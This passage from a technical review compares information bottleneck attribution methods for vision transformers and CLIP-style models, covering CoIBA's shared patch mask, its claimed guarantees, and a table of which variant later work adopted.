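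One remedy is to fit a mask in every layer and combine the heatmaps. This improved the scores, but only for images the classifier was confident about, and it multiplies the computation by the number of layers. CoIBA instead inserts noise into several layers during the same pass and uses one mask for all of them. Each bottleneck receives features that the network computes from the previous bottleneck's noisy output. The objective keeps the label predictable from the last bottleneck and penalises the average information that passes from each bottleneck to the next.

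The shared mask has one value for each image patch, which applies to all channels. Channels with the same number in different layers measure different things, so giving them the same λ would make little sense. For a transformer that cuts a 224 × 224 image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the mask has 196 values, whereas a mask with a value for every feature would typically have 150,528. Hong and colleagues report that treating all channels alike also makes the heatmaps more faithful.

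CoIBA's coarser mask also has far fewer ways to steer the classifier, an advantage the CoIBA paper does not discuss. In the glossy desktop example, the original mask could raise the probability of "desk" by closing only the channels that supported "monitor". CoIBA can only keep or suppress the patch as a whole. It can still choose between patches, so a test with wrong labels would remain useful.

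Hong and colleagues claim a stronger guarantee than the original's, that discarded features are unnecessary in every layer with a bottleneck. The guarantee applies to positions inside the network, but attention may already have copied information from a dark patch to a bright one before the first bottleneck, where it can still affect the prediction. Placing the first bottleneck early would limit this copying.

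CoIBA starts every α at 5, like the original, and optimises the mask for each image. For comparison, Hong and colleagues also ran the original bottleneck on two vision transformers. Møller and colleagues had found no such use in the literature.

### Which version later work uses

The table includes the video extension by Solopova and colleagues, the deepfake study that tried both versions.

| Method | Place of the bottleneck | Fitted for each input | Cost per input |
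|---|---|---|---|
| BERT version (2020) | After layer 9 | A mask over all features | One optimisation |
| InputIBA (2021) | conv4_1 of VGG-16, then the pixels | A deep mask and two pixel masks | 24 s |
| M2IB (2023) | One layer in each encoder | A mask for the image and one for the text | 1.2 s per pair |
| NIB (2025) | One layer in each encoder | Nothing | 0.4 to 0.6 s per pair |
| CoIBA (2025) | Several layers of a vision transformer | One mask over patches, shared by the layers | One optimisation for all layers |
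| Video extension (2025) | Inside Xception | A mask, after a trial of the readout version | One optimisation |
| TIB (2026) | One layer in each encoder | A mask and probably the noise scale | Ten steps with five copies |

The times come from different graphics cards and models, so only large differences mean much.

Six of the seven methods optimise a separate mask for each input. The seventh, NIB, optimises nothing but still computes each explanation from scratch. None of the seven adopted the readout version, which trains a second network to predict the mask, and only Solopova and colleagues appear to have tried it.

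The seven choices were not independent, because M2IB took its set-up from the original per-sample bottleneck, TIB took its own from M2IB, and NIB reused M2IB's model and measures. Anyone who starts from the usage example in the original method's IBA library will also begin with the per-sample version, whichever version gives better heatmaps, because the example fits a mask to each image. The readout version comes as a notebook and trained weights in the separate code for reproducing the 2020 paper.

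The per-sample version is also easier to adapt. It needs a differentiable model, a target and the usual feature statistics, which M2IB replaces with a standard Gaussian. A readout network for CLIP would need the caption as an extra input and a large set of image-text pairs for training. Fitting masks per input is therefore more practical when developing a new method, but we can infer little from this about the quality of the heatmaps a well-trained readout network would produce.
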